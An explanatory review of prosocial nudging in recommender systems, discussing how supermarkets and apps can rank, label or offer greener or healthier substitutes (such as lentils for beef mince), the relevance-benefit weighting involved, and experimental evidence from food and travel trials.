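# Prosocial nudging in recommender systems and the line between helpful influence and manipulation

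## Recommenders, nudges and substitutes

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually based on data about past behaviour or stated preferences. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and news sites to fill a front page. Most are designed to predict what the user will like, click or buy, and to put it near the top. The same software can steer people away from what they would otherwise have picked. A supermarket's website can list lentils above beef, and a travel site can point visitors to a quieter museum. Steering that is meant to benefit other people, animals or the environment is a prosocial nudge.

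Suppose a shopper planning to make bolognese searches a supermarket's website for "mince" and puts a pack of beef mince in the basket. The system suggests an alternative, such as plant-based mince or a tin of lentils. Several parts of the software could have produced that suggestion, and they influence the shopper in different ways.

### From catalogue to list

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe how a recommender usually chooses what to show. The system starts with a pool of items, which may number in the billions, excluding any that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate for relevance, and the highest-scoring items become the user's list. The score typically predicts engagement, by which Stray and colleagues mean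 ordinary user behaviour (a click, a purchase, time spent) that the operator takes as a sign of value to someone. Many systems then compare the listed items with each other and re-rank them, so that the shopper does not see ten near-identical packs of mince.

Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, write this last adjustment as a formula. If s(u, i) is the relevance of item i to user u, the adjusted score is

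s′(u, i) = g(s(u, i), δ(i), γ(i)),

where δ corrects for diversity, γ corrects for freshness, and g is whatever rule the operator uses to combine them. Nothing ties the formula to diversity or freshness. A term for carbon emissions or saturated fat would fit in the same slot.

The list often comes with a short explanation, such as "because you bought pasta". Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, point out that such text can serve several goals at once, such as showing the system's reasoning, helping the user choose faster or persuading the user to take the item. They argue that researchers have neglected explanations as a way to nudge users, and that language models now make it feasible to write a separate explanation for every pairing of user and item.

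### Why the order matters

People look at the top of a list first, and many never reach the bottom. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that randomly shuffling the top results for searches typed into the search box can cut bookings by 8%. The company then ran the same shuffle on mobile searches made from the map, where listings appear as pins and none comes first, and it made no difference.

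Higher-ranked listings drew more clicks on the map too, even though the shuffle had shown that rank had no effect there. Presumably the better listings had the higher ranks. A drop in clicks at lower positions is therefore weak evidence that position causes clicks, and only an experiment that varies the order can settle whether it does.

*The Power of Rankings* uses such an experiment, run at the travel site Expedia. The order of the hotels changed which ones people looked at, but once someone had looked at a hotel, its position had no further effect on whether they booked it. The average effect of a position was $1.92, less than earlier estimates made without experimental variation. If groceries work the same way, moving lentils up the page will mean more shoppers see them but won't change how much anyone likes them. Groceries may well differ, since a weekly shop involves much less deliberation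 than a hotel booking.

Designers cannot avoid this influence, because every list has some order. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) treat even an ordinary recommender as a set of nudges. They count fourteen mechanisms that come with the format, including hiding most of the catalogue and ordering what remains. A supermarket that lists beef first, for example, is already steering its customers. Adding prosocial ranking therefore changes the direction of an existing influence, but this does not mean that every way of steering is equally good.

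### Nudge, persuasion, substitute

Choice architecture is the way options are selected, ordered, described and set as defaults for the person choosing. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or noticeably changing their cost. Putting plant-based mince at the top of the page is a nudge, cutting its price by £1 is an incentive, and delisting beef is a restriction. In a recommender, the line between a nudge and a restriction can blur. Jesse and Jannach observe that a system which filters some options out entirely, because it predicts that the user will not want them, no longer respects freedom of choice, which some definitions of digital nudging require.

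For the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, a nudge was supposed to help people make decisions that were better for themselves. Jesse and Jannach note that this definition, read strictly, excludes an airline website that uses clever design to sell unneeded extras. It would also exclude a nudge meant only to help somebody other than the chooser. Recent work on recommenders mostly drops the condition that the chooser must benefit. For Halimeh and colleagues, a nudge guides behaviour toward whatever outcome the designer intends. That wider sense is the practical one here, but it means that calling something a nudge no longer implies that it is good for anyone in particular.

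Persuasion is an attempt to change belief or behaviour by communication, without coercion or deception. A nudge rearranges the options, while persuasion addresses the person, but in a recommender the two overlap. The line "most shoppers who viewed this chose the plant-based version" is persuasion because it is a message, and a nudge because it slightly changes how the page presents an option. Jesse and Jannach do not insist on a strict boundary, because the two concepts come from different disciplines but share the aim of influencing what people do. Halimeh and colleagues follow them, and add that what one paper calls a nudge another may call a "persuasive cue". This loose boundary seems right for cataloguing techniques, but it means that we cannot use either label to judge whether a given technique is acceptable.

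A substitute is an item that can serve the same purpose as the one the user chose or was about to choose. In *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products*, McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec (2015) distinguish substitutes, which people can buy instead of each other, from complements, which people can buy in addition. For the shopper with the mince, lentils are a substitute and a jar of tomato sauce is a complement. Shops recommend both, but only the substitute can replace the beef. Whether an item is a substitute also depends on the purpose. Lentils work in bolognese but would disappoint someone planning burgers, and a shop cannot always tell from the basket which meal the shopper has in mind.

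### Who is the nudge for?

Hagman, Andersson, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Public Views on Policies Involving Nudges*, divide nudges into pro-self ones, which focus on private welfare, and pro-social ones, which focus on social welfare. The 952 Swedes and Americans they surveyed accepted pro-social nudges less readily than pro-self ones.

Many food swaps benefit both the shopper and other people. Replacing beef with lentils reduces the shopper's saturated fat intake and lowers emissions for everybody else. Research tends to combine these aims too. Alsaeed, Adam and colleagues (2025), for example, reviewed 74 papers on digital nudges in online supermarkets, with healthier and more sustainable choices as a joint goal. The overlap lets a designer promote the same swap for either reason, but it also makes experiments harder to interpret, since a shopper who accepts the lentils may be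 thinking of their health and not of the climate.

Prosocial aims can also conflict with one another. Replacing beef mince with chicken mince lowers the carbon footprint, but more animals die for the same amount of food because each chicken yields so little meat. Calling a system "prosocial" therefore doesn't settle which others it is meant to serve.

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, sort the parties with a stake in a recommendation into four groups. Users receive the recommendation. Providers supply the items, and here they include both the beef producer and the firm that makes the plant-based mince. The system is the platform, here the supermarket, which has its own interests. Society includes everyone affected indirectly. One of their examples is a wildlife reserve harmed by a recommender that keeps sending people along a popular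 route.

The groups can overlap, most obviously when a platform sells its own goods. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) examined how Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart place their own brands in search results. In a controlled experiment, Amazon's own-brand products drew many more orders when placed according to Amazon's strategy than when placed at random. A supermarket that sells its own plant-based mince would have a similar motive to recommend it, and shoppers could not easily tell that motive from concern for the planet.

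Society is the easiest of the four to leave out of the software. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, work with only three parties (consumers, providers and the system), but they state precisely what changes once a recommender serves anyone besides the user. They describe a recommender as a function f(u, i, R) that takes a user u, an item i and the record R of past interactions, and returns a score. In a purely user-oriented system the scores should keep the order of the user's own preferences:

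if r(u, i) ≥ r(u, j), then f(u, i, R) ≥ f(u, j, R),

where r(u, i) is the user's recorded response to item i, such as a rating or a purchase. A shopper who has bought beef mince ten times and lentils never should see beef ranked at least as high. A system that puts the lentils first for the sake of the climate breaks the condition, and its ranking is no longer just a forecast of what the shopper wants.

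Milano and colleagues argue that shoppers' own preferences cannot be relied on to produce the greener list because of a public-goods problem. Individual customers may prefer the cheaper product and care little about its packaging or how far it has travelled, even though the same people would collectively prefer less environmental damage. A recommender that learns only from individual purchases will reproduce the individual preference and miss the collective one.

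The obvious complaint is paternalism. Fabbri (2023), in *Social Influence for Societal Interest*, acknowledges that steering users for society's benefit could put the designer's ethical judgement above the user's interest. He proposes that the system ask users questions about what it is going to recommend, which would make them aware of the implications of their preferences without narrowing what they see. This answers much of the complaint, but people use recommenders because they take little effort, and a shopper with forty items to buy will not answer a question about each one.

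### What researchers had tested by 2020

Jesse and Jannach set out to catalogue every nudging mechanism in the literature and to check which anyone had tried in a recommender. They found 87 mechanisms in 63 relevant papers and sorted them into four categories and 13 subcategories. The counts below come from the entries in the survey's appendix, which add up to 87; the main text gives slightly different figures for two categories.

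| Category | What it changes | Mechanisms | With the beef mince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision information | What the page tells the user, and how | 42 | A carbon label on each pack |
| Decision structure | The arrangement of options, defaults and effort | 22 | Plant-based mince at the top of the list |
| Decision assistance | Help in carrying out an intention | 12 | A reminder of the shopper's goal to eat less meat |
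| Social decision appeal | The social and emotional side of the message | 11 | "Most shoppers like you chose this" |

The first three categories came from earlier work. Jesse and Jannach added social decision appeal, the category closest to prosocial nudging, because existing schemes had no good place for emotional and moral messages. Two of its mechanisms concern the messenger's reputation. Five give the user a social reference point, such as a norm or the view of an opinion leader. The remaining four come under "instigate empathy": a character whose state changes with the user's behaviour, feelings of reciprocity, moral suasion (an appeal to responsibility) and praise for good conduct. This label uses "empathy" loosely, since telling a shopper that lentils are the responsible choice does not necessarily make the shopper feel for anybody.

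Researchers had explored 18 of the 87 mechanisms in recommenders. The gap was widest where prosocial nudging would need evidence. Only two of the 18 were social appeals, both claims that a majority or a particular group accepts something. One study of news recommendation tested both, and neither worked. Nobody had tested reciprocity, moral suasion or empathy with a character.

The results for the other mechanisms were better, but the evidence was limited. Eleven studies measured behaviour, and eight of them found that at least one nudge had an effect. Two of the three studies that found no effect had tested suggesting healthier alternatives to food, which closely resembles the mince case. Excluding two outliers, the median study had 100 participants, and only two papers looked at long-term effects. No researchers asked participants whether they felt manipulated. Jesse and Jannach acknowledge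 that some researchers study the same effects under other names, so their search for the word "nudge" may have missed relevant experiments.

Later reviews suggest that researchers have been slow to combine recommenders with nudges. Forberger, Reisch and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention*, searched the literature up to October 2023 and found 68 relevant articles, two of which combined a recommender with digital nudges. *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems Current Status and Future Directions* (2025) judges that food recommenders have had limited direct influence on healthy eating, and proposes building nudges into them. For sustainable choices, *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) names ranking and visual salience among the most studied tools, while social appeals are less studied.

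### Four places to act on a basket

The supermarket's software can first influence the shopper's choice when they search for "mince". It can rank the plant-based version above the beef, and the shopper will probably never know that the results could have been ordered differently.

If the shopper picks the beef anyway, the system can make a swap offer, a prompt that proposes a specific substitute at the moment of selection. This is much more visible than a change of rank, and the shopper can refuse it. But a prompt that hides its "no thanks" button would be a dark pattern, an interface that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make.

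The wording on the prompt or beside the item in the list can also vary while the product and price stay the same. Lentils, for example, can come with a plain carbon figure, a social-benefit appeal (a message that the choice does good for others), a descriptive social norm (a statement of what most people do) or an empathy appeal (a message that tries to make the shopper feel for someone affected by the choice).

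The system can also match the wording to the user. A shopper whose past orders suggest an interest in health might read about saturated fat, while one who buys free-range eggs might read about cattle. Jesse and Jannach saw untapped potential in personalising nudges like this. Shoppers are also least able to see what is going on when nudges are personalised, because each person sees only their own message. Philosophers have proposed hiddenness as one possible mark of manipulation.

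## How a recommender chooses and ranks a substitute

A recommender uses much the same calculation to order the search results for "mince" and to pick a product for a swap offer. It collects possible substitutes, estimates how well each would suit the shopper and how much good it would do, combines the two estimates into a score and sorts them by that score.

### Finding something that would do instead

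A recommender can use shopping behaviour to identify substitutes. Products that people view in the same visit but seldom buy together, such as beef mince and pork mince, are probably substitutes, while those often bought together, such as mince and tinned tomatoes, are probably complements. New products have no such history, so a system may also have to compare product descriptions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMGreenRec*, do this with a model that reads two products' descriptions together and returns a relatedness score between 0 and 1. For each candidate c, they average the score over every item s in the shopper's current session S:

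score(c) = (1/|S|) × Σ score(s, c).

They start with 100 candidates and keep the top 20. This suits their purpose of predicting the next item the shopper will want, but it could go wrong for substitutes. If the session contains spaghetti and tomatoes as well as beef mince, parmesan may well outscore lentils because it is related to everything in the basket, even though it can't replace the beef. A system looking for a substitute should compare candidates with the beef mince alone, or remove the complements first.

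A substitute can be similar to the chosen item and still not appeal to the shopper. Pork mince is very close to beef mince, but many Muslim and Jewish shoppers will not want it. The relevance score therefore has to reflect both how similar the substitute is and what the system knows about the shopper.

### Weighing relevance against benefit

The benefit score measures whatever the operator has decided to promote. For carbon, it could be one minus the item's footprint, with footprints scaled to run from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine the two scores is a weighted average:

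score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × benefit,

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the system ignores the benefit, and at λ = 1 it ignores the shopper's tastes. With some invented values for the mince, the scores come out as follows.

| Substitute | Relevance | Benefit | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork mince | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.90** | 0.72 | 0.48 |
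| Plant mince | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | **0.73** | 0.77 |
| Lentils | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.565 | **0.785** |

Pork ranks first until λ reaches about 0.29, plant mince from there to about 0.67, and lentils above that. Some of the margins are tiny. At λ = 0.3, cutting the plant mince's benefit from 0.8 to 0.75 would make pork rank first again.

The operator, here someone at the supermarket, sets λ. Data can't determine the right value, because λ expresses how much of the shopper's preference the supermarket is willing to trade for a given amount of good to others. *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation* (Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues, 2025) adds that the weight is difficult to choose by hand, since a sensible value depends on the algorithm, the user and the application. The supermarket could let shoppers set λ with a slider, though presumably most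 would never use it.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the operator scales the benefit. Suppose the supermarket scales footprints so that the worst product in the catalogue scores 1, and then starts selling a product with ten times that footprint. Every other product's footprint score falls to a tenth of its old value, so the benefits of pork, plant mince and lentils become 0.93, 0.98 and 0.995. These differ so little that pork stays on top until λ reaches 0.8, and the supermarket has more or less switched off its climate policy without changing λ.

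### What carbon-aware re-ranking gives up

Two recent studies apply this formula to large datasets and measure how much it reduces accuracy. Both hide some of the users' past ratings or reviews from the system and check whether it ranks the hidden items highly. They measure accuracy with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when good items are nearer the top of the list.

Kalisvaart and colleagues used 247,521 ratings that 32,093 Food.com users gave to 5,605 recipes. They calculated each recipe's footprint from its ingredients and converted it to a "greenness" score from 0 to 5. None of the standard algorithms they tried favoured greener recipes. They then re-ranked the results with the weighted average. For one standard algorithm, a weight equivalent to λ = 0.4 raised the greenness of the top 20 by 72.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.7%.

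The 72.6% rise in greenness does not mean 72.6% less carbon, because greenness is a logarithmic score and the list measure gives extra weight to the greenest recipes. The 2.7% loss in accuracy is also larger than it seems. In the test, 77% of the Food.com ratings were five out of five, so even a random order scored 0.86. The algorithm scored 0.95 before re-ranking, so the loss is more than a quarter of its advantage over a random order.

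*Trading Engagement for Sustainability* covers 72,000 Amazon products in three categories: electronics, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors. It uses reviews as a proxy for engagement. Three recommendation models each picked 100 candidates per user, and the re-ranker chose ten of them. The re-ranker subtracts λ × footprint, whereas the formula above adds λ × benefit, but both give the same order if benefit is one minus footprint. The study tested how far the average footprint of the ten could fall before accuracy dropped by more than 5%. With two of the models, the footprint could typically fall by 70% to 86%. With the third, which was the most accurate to begin with, it could fall by only 7.6% in electronics but by more than 80% in home and kitchen. The paper attributes this model's results to its tendency to score its top items further above the rest, so that moving them reduces accuracy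 more.

The paper also suggests that the home and kitchen category offers many low-carbon substitutes of similar usefulness, which may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The re-ranker chose among 100 products that a user might want from a whole category, without checking whether they served the same purpose. A system could greatly cut the footprint of a list of electronics by recommending cables in place of televisions, but someone who needs a television would still buy one.

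### Poor footprint data

Almost no Amazon product has a published carbon footprint, so *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* used a small language model to estimate each one from the product's title and the known footprints of five similar products, drawn from a set of 866. In a test on consumer-scale products with known footprints, the median error was 58.6 kg of CO₂ equivalent. The rank correlation between estimated and true footprints was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Averaging the footprints of the five similar products gave larger errors but a better ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

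The study then measured its carbon savings with the same estimates it had used for re-ranking. If the model underestimates a product's footprint, the re-ranker moves the product up the list and the study counts the error as a saving. Because re-ranking favors products with the lowest estimates, it will tend to promote underestimated ones, so the true savings are probably smaller than reported.

Food data is also rough. Recipes contain quantities like "two chicken breasts", so Kalisvaart and colleagues had four students look up likely weights on Google. They took most footprints from a single website. When they checked 100 ingredients, 92 had been matched to a suitable entry, but this does not show that the numbers in those entries were right. They recommend treating the results as a quality indicator, not as precise values. The results are good enough to rank lentils above beef, because the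 gap is so large, but they are a much less convincing reason to rank one brand of plant mince above another.

### The best substitute or the likeliest

Lentils do the most good in the example, but only if the shopper accepts them. Suppose that relevance were the probability of acceptance and that beef had a benefit of zero. The expected benefit of each suggestion would then be its relevance times its benefit: 0.27 for pork, 0.56 for plant mince and 0.38 for lentils. Plant mince would rank first, and there would be no λ to choose. But this method needs a real probability of acceptance, which a relevance score is not.

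In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked 1,589 Americans online which kind of advice an app should give. Each person saw two pieces of advice about driving to an airport, investing for retirement, training for a race or living more healthily. In one version, the first piece of advice gave followers a 90% chance of success, but only 15% of users would follow it. The second reversed the numbers. The other version likewise used 60% and 45%.

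Within each pair, the expected success rate is the same, at 13.5% in one pair (90% × 15%, in either order) and 27% in the other. Participants also learned that users who ignored the advice had a 1% chance of success, which favours the more effective advice by less than a percentage point. Someone who cared only about how many users succeed should therefore have been close to indifferent.

Of the 817 people in the main analysis, 80.5% preferred the advice that was more likely to work for those who followed it. The share was 89.6% for the airport route and about 74% for both the race and healthier living. Answering as the app's developer, as its user or as a judge of which advice was more ethical made no significant difference. Many said that following the advice was the individual's own responsibility. Those who preferred the other advice often argued that it was better for more people to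 make some progress.

The 80.5% figure is probably too high for the general public. Dove and colleagues excluded 444 people who failed a question testing whether they understood that the two percentages were independent, and only 65.9% of those people preferred the more effective advice.

The scenarios also don't show that the supermarket should suggest lentils, because they all concerned the user's own goal, and a user who ignored good advice mainly hurt themselves. When a shopper rejects the lentils, the harm falls on other people, who had no say in the decision. That makes "It's up to the individual" a much weaker argument and strengthens the case for suggesting the plant mince. Partial success also counts here, unlike for a driver trying to catch a flight, because replacing beef with something slightly less green than lentils still achieves most of the environmental benefit.

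### What reordering did to people's orders

The re-ranking results above don't show what people do when they see the new list. In *Choice architecture promotes sustainable choices in online food-delivery apps*, Lohmann, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that comes closer. They asked 4,008 UK adults to order dinner on a simulated delivery app with nine restaurants and 164 items. Each person had £20 to spend and a 1 in 30 chance of receiving the meal and any unspent money, which gave them some reason to choose honestly.

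The team randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the app. The control version listed everything in random order. The second added a clearly marked meat tax, which raised the price of meat items by 10% on average, and the third added traffic-light carbon labels. The fourth sorted restaurants and their menus from lowest to highest carbon, with no labels or explanation. This sorting corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula.

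| Version | Average footprint of an order (kg CO₂e) |
|---|---|
| Control | 2.55 |
| Meat tax | 2.47 |
| Carbon labels | 2.54 |
| Low-carbon first | 2.24 |

Only the reordering had a statistically significant effect, cutting the average footprint by 12%. It also cut calories by 5%, and people who saw the new order reported being more satisfied with their choice than the control group did. The satisfaction result is evidence against treating lost accuracy as a loss to the user. An offline test penalizes a system for demoting the item someone would have picked, even if they would have been just as happy with the alternative.

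The reordering worked better on people who finished in under a minute, which fits the idea that it influences quick decisions. Labels did cut emissions among participants who already knew a lot about the carbon impact of food, and the estimated effect in that group was larger than that of reordering.

However, reordering did not change the share of people who chose a meat main. They seem to have switched to lower-carbon dishes without giving up meat. *Increasing the Consumption of Environmentally Friendly Foods in a University Dining Hall* found something similar with real purchases. Low-carbon dishes sold better at the top of the menu than at the bottom, and sales of pork, poultry and cheese fell when they were at the end, but beef sales stayed the same. These results suggest reordering may not sway our shopper, who has already decided on beef. If it does, the shopper may well switch to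 pork.

The 12% might also not carry over to a real app. Lohmann and colleagues compared their carbon ranking with a random one, but no delivery company lists its restaurants at random. Each person in the study ordered only once, whereas regular customers might learn to scroll down to their favourites.

### Decoys

A supermarket can also use its recommender to influence a choice by adding an option that it expects no one to take. Suppose the beef mince costs £2.50 and has a carbon footprint of 10 kg, while the plant mince costs £3 and has a footprint of 1 kg. The supermarket then adds a second plant mince that costs £3.50 and has a footprint of 2 kg. This one is worse than the first plant mince on both price and carbon, but still has a smaller footprint than the beef. It is a decoy, an inferior option added to make another look better. If shoppers found the two plant minces equally appealing,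 the formula would rank the decoy below the first at every λ, so the supermarket would have to add it deliberately.

Chvirova, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoy Effect in Recommender Systems*, tested decoys as a remedy for overcrowded tourist destinations. In focus-group experiments, a decoy redirected people to less crowded places, and it was more effective at changing where they went than when they went. Personal preferences and past experience often mattered more than the decoy.

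Larger and more realistic tests give little reason to expect decoys to work well. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, added decoys to the recommendations on a working flight-comparison site. The site already recommended the cheapest and fastest itineraries, and the decoy was a third that was clearly worse than one of them. They found no general effect across more than 140,000 searches. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* reports laboratory experiments in which decoys raised demand for the option they were meant to promote when everyone saw the same recommendations, but lowered it when the recommendations were personalised. The suggested reason is that people expect a personalised recommendation to be good, so an obviously bad one makes them doubt the system. If so, decoys are poorly suited to a supermarket that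 personalises its suggestions.

Honest suggestions may be enough to steer people to a substitute. *Tourists go to the place they know*, from BUas, a Dutch university of applied sciences, describes a 2021 field test with 155 campsite guests. Plain tips about lesser-known attractions changed where the guests went without changing how they rated their holiday.

### Hidden weights and the seller's margin

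*Trading Engagement for Sustainability* argues for keeping λ as an explicit setting so that outsiders can inspect it. Newer designs make this harder. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, language models weigh relevance against sustainability by following a written prompt, which other language models revise when the predictions are poor. There is no λ to inspect, and the people running the system could not easily say how much relevance it gives up for a greener product. Even where λ exists, shoppers would learn very little from the number alone because of the scaling problem. A legal duty to disclose ranking criteria will help only if it also covers the benefit term.

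That term is also the easiest place to cheat. Suppose the supermarket calls it "sustainability" but fills it with profit margins of 0.3 for pork, 0.8 for its own-brand plant mince and 0.1 for the cheap tin of lentils. At λ = 0.3 the scores are 0.72, 0.73 and 0.31. Plant mince ranks first, pork second and lentils last, just as they did with the real sustainability scores, so nobody could detect the switch from the list. At λ = 0.7 the real scores would put lentils first, but the profit margins would still put plant mince first.

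Lohmann and colleagues point out that delivery platforms invest heavily in ordering items to maximise profit, and that some earn revenue from restaurants that pay to appear at the top. They suggest that regulation may therefore be necessary. An auditor could look for products, such as the lentils, that would rank differently by carbon than by margin, and check which of the two the ranking follows. But this requires knowing the margins, which supermarkets have strong reasons to keep private.

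## Offering a swap at the moment of choice

Reordering the search results may have little effect on a shopper who has already decided to buy beef. A swap offer comes after that decision, as the shopper adds the beef to the basket.

### From the click to the basket

Most designs offer a swap when a shopper adds a product that fails some test. The test can be a simple list. Barløse, Eliaz and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Spillovers from Promoting Healthier Consumer Choices*, worked with a dietitian to pick 78 common foods with healthier alternatives, and shoppers on an Israeli grocery site saw a prompt whenever they added one. Grummon, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, graded the products in a test shop A, B, C, D or F, and the shop offered a swap whenever someone tried to add a product graded C or worse.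 A person can check every pairing on a list in advance, while grades cover the whole catalogue but can produce stranger matches. *Effectiveness of a Sodium-Reduction Smartphone App and Reduced-Sodium Salt* describes a phone app for physical shops that suggests less salty products when a shopper scans a barcode.

The software then filters the catalogue for products that could replace the chosen one. Forwood, Ahern and colleagues (2015), in *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases*, required an alternative to come from the same shelf, cost and weigh within 10% of the original, and contain at least 100 kJ less energy per 100 g. One resulting offer replaced a bag of Maltesers with a Crunchie bar, which has about 8% less energy per gram, a difference that seems unlikely to change anyone's diet much. Koutoukidis, Jebb and colleagues (2019), in *Prominent positioning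 and food swaps are effective interventions*, allowed looser matches, with 60% to 140% of the original's weight and up to twice its price, as long as the alternative had at least 2 g less saturated fat per 100 g.

Filtering by category can rule out good swaps for beef mince. Grummon and colleagues' shop looked for alternatives first in the chosen product's subcategory, then in its category, then in its department. If a supermarket files lentils under tinned goods, this kind of search will never suggest them in place of mince, however green they are. Somebody would have to link the two by hand, or the system would have to learn that both go into bolognese.

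Next, the shopper sees the alternatives. Koutoukidis and colleagues showed one, Forwood and colleagues showed two, and Grummon and colleagues showed as many as eight at a time, with more on request. The Israeli prompt listed each alternative's price and the reason it was healthier, such as reduced fat, and shoppers could switch with one click. The prompt appeared automatically, whereas the site's existing "Swap and Save" button suggested cheaper products only when shoppers pressed it. They considered those cheaper products only about 2.5% of the time.

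Designs also differ in what happens after a refusal. Koutoukidis and colleagues' shop stopped offering swaps for a food once the participant had turned one down. The Israeli site repeated the prompt every time a shopper added one of the 78 foods, for four months. Someone who buys beef mince every week would see about 17 prompts in that time, and the repetition could persuade or annoy them.

### The first trial of greener swaps

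Bentil, Hillier and colleagues' *A Systematic Review of Food Swap Interventions used in Grocery Store Settings* found 11 trials in the literature up to January 2025. All offered healthier products, and none examined whether swaps could make shopping more sustainable. Grummon and colleagues tested this a few months later.

The researchers recruited 1,201 US adults through the online research panel Prolific. Each person shopped three times, about a week apart, in a simulated shop that copied the products and prices of a large American grocery chain. Participants had a budget of about $50 for drinks, ready meals, dairy, meat and meat alternatives, soups, and snacks. On the first visit, nobody saw labels or offers. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of four groups for the other two visits.

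The control arm kept the plain shop. The climate arm showed a grade beside every product, based on how its carbon footprint compared with those of other products in its food group. It offered A and B products in place of anything graded lower. The health arm did the same with nutrition grades. The combined arm showed both grades and used both to choose its offers.

The combined arm offered a swap when a food got a C or worse on either measure, but only if the substitute was better on at least one measure, no worse on the other, and graded B or higher on both. Suppose that beef mince gets an F for climate and a C for nutrition, while a salty plant mince gets an A and a C. The climate arm would suggest the plant mince, but the combined arm would not, because of the C for nutrition. Lentils with two As would qualify in both arms. The example is realistic, since Grummon and colleagues name imitation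 meats among the low-carbon foods that can be relatively unhealthy.

Koutoukidis and colleagues' trial gives a reason to want a guardrail. When they sorted products by saturated fat alone, sugar's share of the basket's energy rose from 15.4% to 17.7%, mostly because the less fatty desserts had more sugar.

The table shows how each arm in Grummon and colleagues' trial changed relative to the control arm. The last row is the average number of offers multiplied by the average acceptance rate.

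| | Climate swaps | Health swaps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthfulness (scale of 1 to 100) | +2.4 | +4.7 | +4.0 |
| Carbon footprint (kg CO₂e per kg of food) | −3.3 | −0.4 (not significant) | −2.8 |
| Offers per visit | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of offers accepted | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Swaps per visit | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Before the offers began, the average selection scored 57.7 for healthfulness and had a carbon footprint of 8.5 kg. The footprint fell by about 39% in the climate arm and about 33% in the combined arm. The combined arm did not differ significantly from the climate arm on carbon or from the health arm on healthfulness, so the guardrail seems not to have reduced either benefit by much.

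Climate swaps also made the baskets healthier, but health swaps did not make them greener. Grummon and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which people assume that greener food is also healthier. However, after correction for multiple tests, people in the climate arm did not report thinking about health significantly more than the control group did. There is also a simpler explanation, since low-carbon products in the shop were healthier on average and someone choosing purely by carbon would therefore have ended up with a healthier basket. Choosing by health need not lower carbon, because a healthier substitute for beef mince might be leaner beef mince.

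### Did the swaps cut the carbon?

A 39% reduction is large for an average of 0.6 accepted swaps per visit. People picked 11.3 products per visit on average, so lowering the average footprint by 3.3 kg means cutting the sum of the products' per-kilogram footprints by about 37 kg. If accepted swaps accounted for the whole reduction, each one would have had to save about 62 kg per kilogram of food, more than seven times the average product's footprint. Replacing beef with beans might save nearly that much, but replacing one yoghurt with another could not.

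The labels probably produced much of the effect before any prompt appeared. Grades C, D and F covered 60% of the products in each food group, yet only about 21% of the products people chose in the climate arm led to an offer. Some of that gap may reflect what people would have bought anyway, and some may come from shoppers who chose differently after seeing a prompt once. Grummon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the labels and the swaps, because nobody in the trial saw one without the other.

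All three kinds of swap also made people feel slightly worse. Guilt, shame and worry rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while pride, inspiration and reassurance did not change. Some scholars count such feelings as an "emotional tax" to weigh against the benefits, and others regard them as a reasonable response to learning something unwelcome about one's food. Most people still approved of shops introducing these features, with approval ranging from 77% for climate swaps to 87% for health labels.

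The trial has other limits. Half the participants were aged 18 to 25, by design, and nearly three-quarters had a degree. Nobody paid for or received their groceries, although the researchers had told them that 25 people would. The carbon measure is an average per kilogram across products, so it does not show how much a whole shop's emissions fell. Two visits a week apart can't show whether people would start to ignore the prompts, though the effect on carbon was no weaker on the second visit.

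### Swaps compared with ordering and labels

Other trials tested swaps on their own. Koutoukidis and colleagues randomly assigned 1,240 UK adults to a simulated supermarket that offered swaps, sorted products from least to most saturated fat, did both, or did neither. Participants shopped from a list of ten foods, and 1,088 completed the task.

In the plain shop, saturated fat supplied 25.7% of the energy in the average basket. Offering swaps lowered this by 2.0 percentage points, reordering by 5.0, and doing both by 5.4. Adding swaps to the reordered shop therefore made almost no difference. With swaps alone, the typical participant saw seven offers and accepted about one. When the shop was also reordered, the typical participant saw four and accepted none.

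Koutoukidis and colleagues suggest that reordering works better because it acts on quick, automatic choices, whereas considering a swap takes effort. They also note that reordering came first, which left fewer fatty products to swap. Another possible factor is that participants who scrolled past the leaner options to reach a fattier one presumably wanted it, like the shopper who is set on beef.

This comparison may make reordering look more effective than it is, because people who want to finish a paid task quickly have a reason to pick whatever is at the top. However, participants in this trial did browse almost three pages for every product they bought. Reordering was the more effective tool and also the less visible one, since the shop never told people that it had sorted the products by fat.

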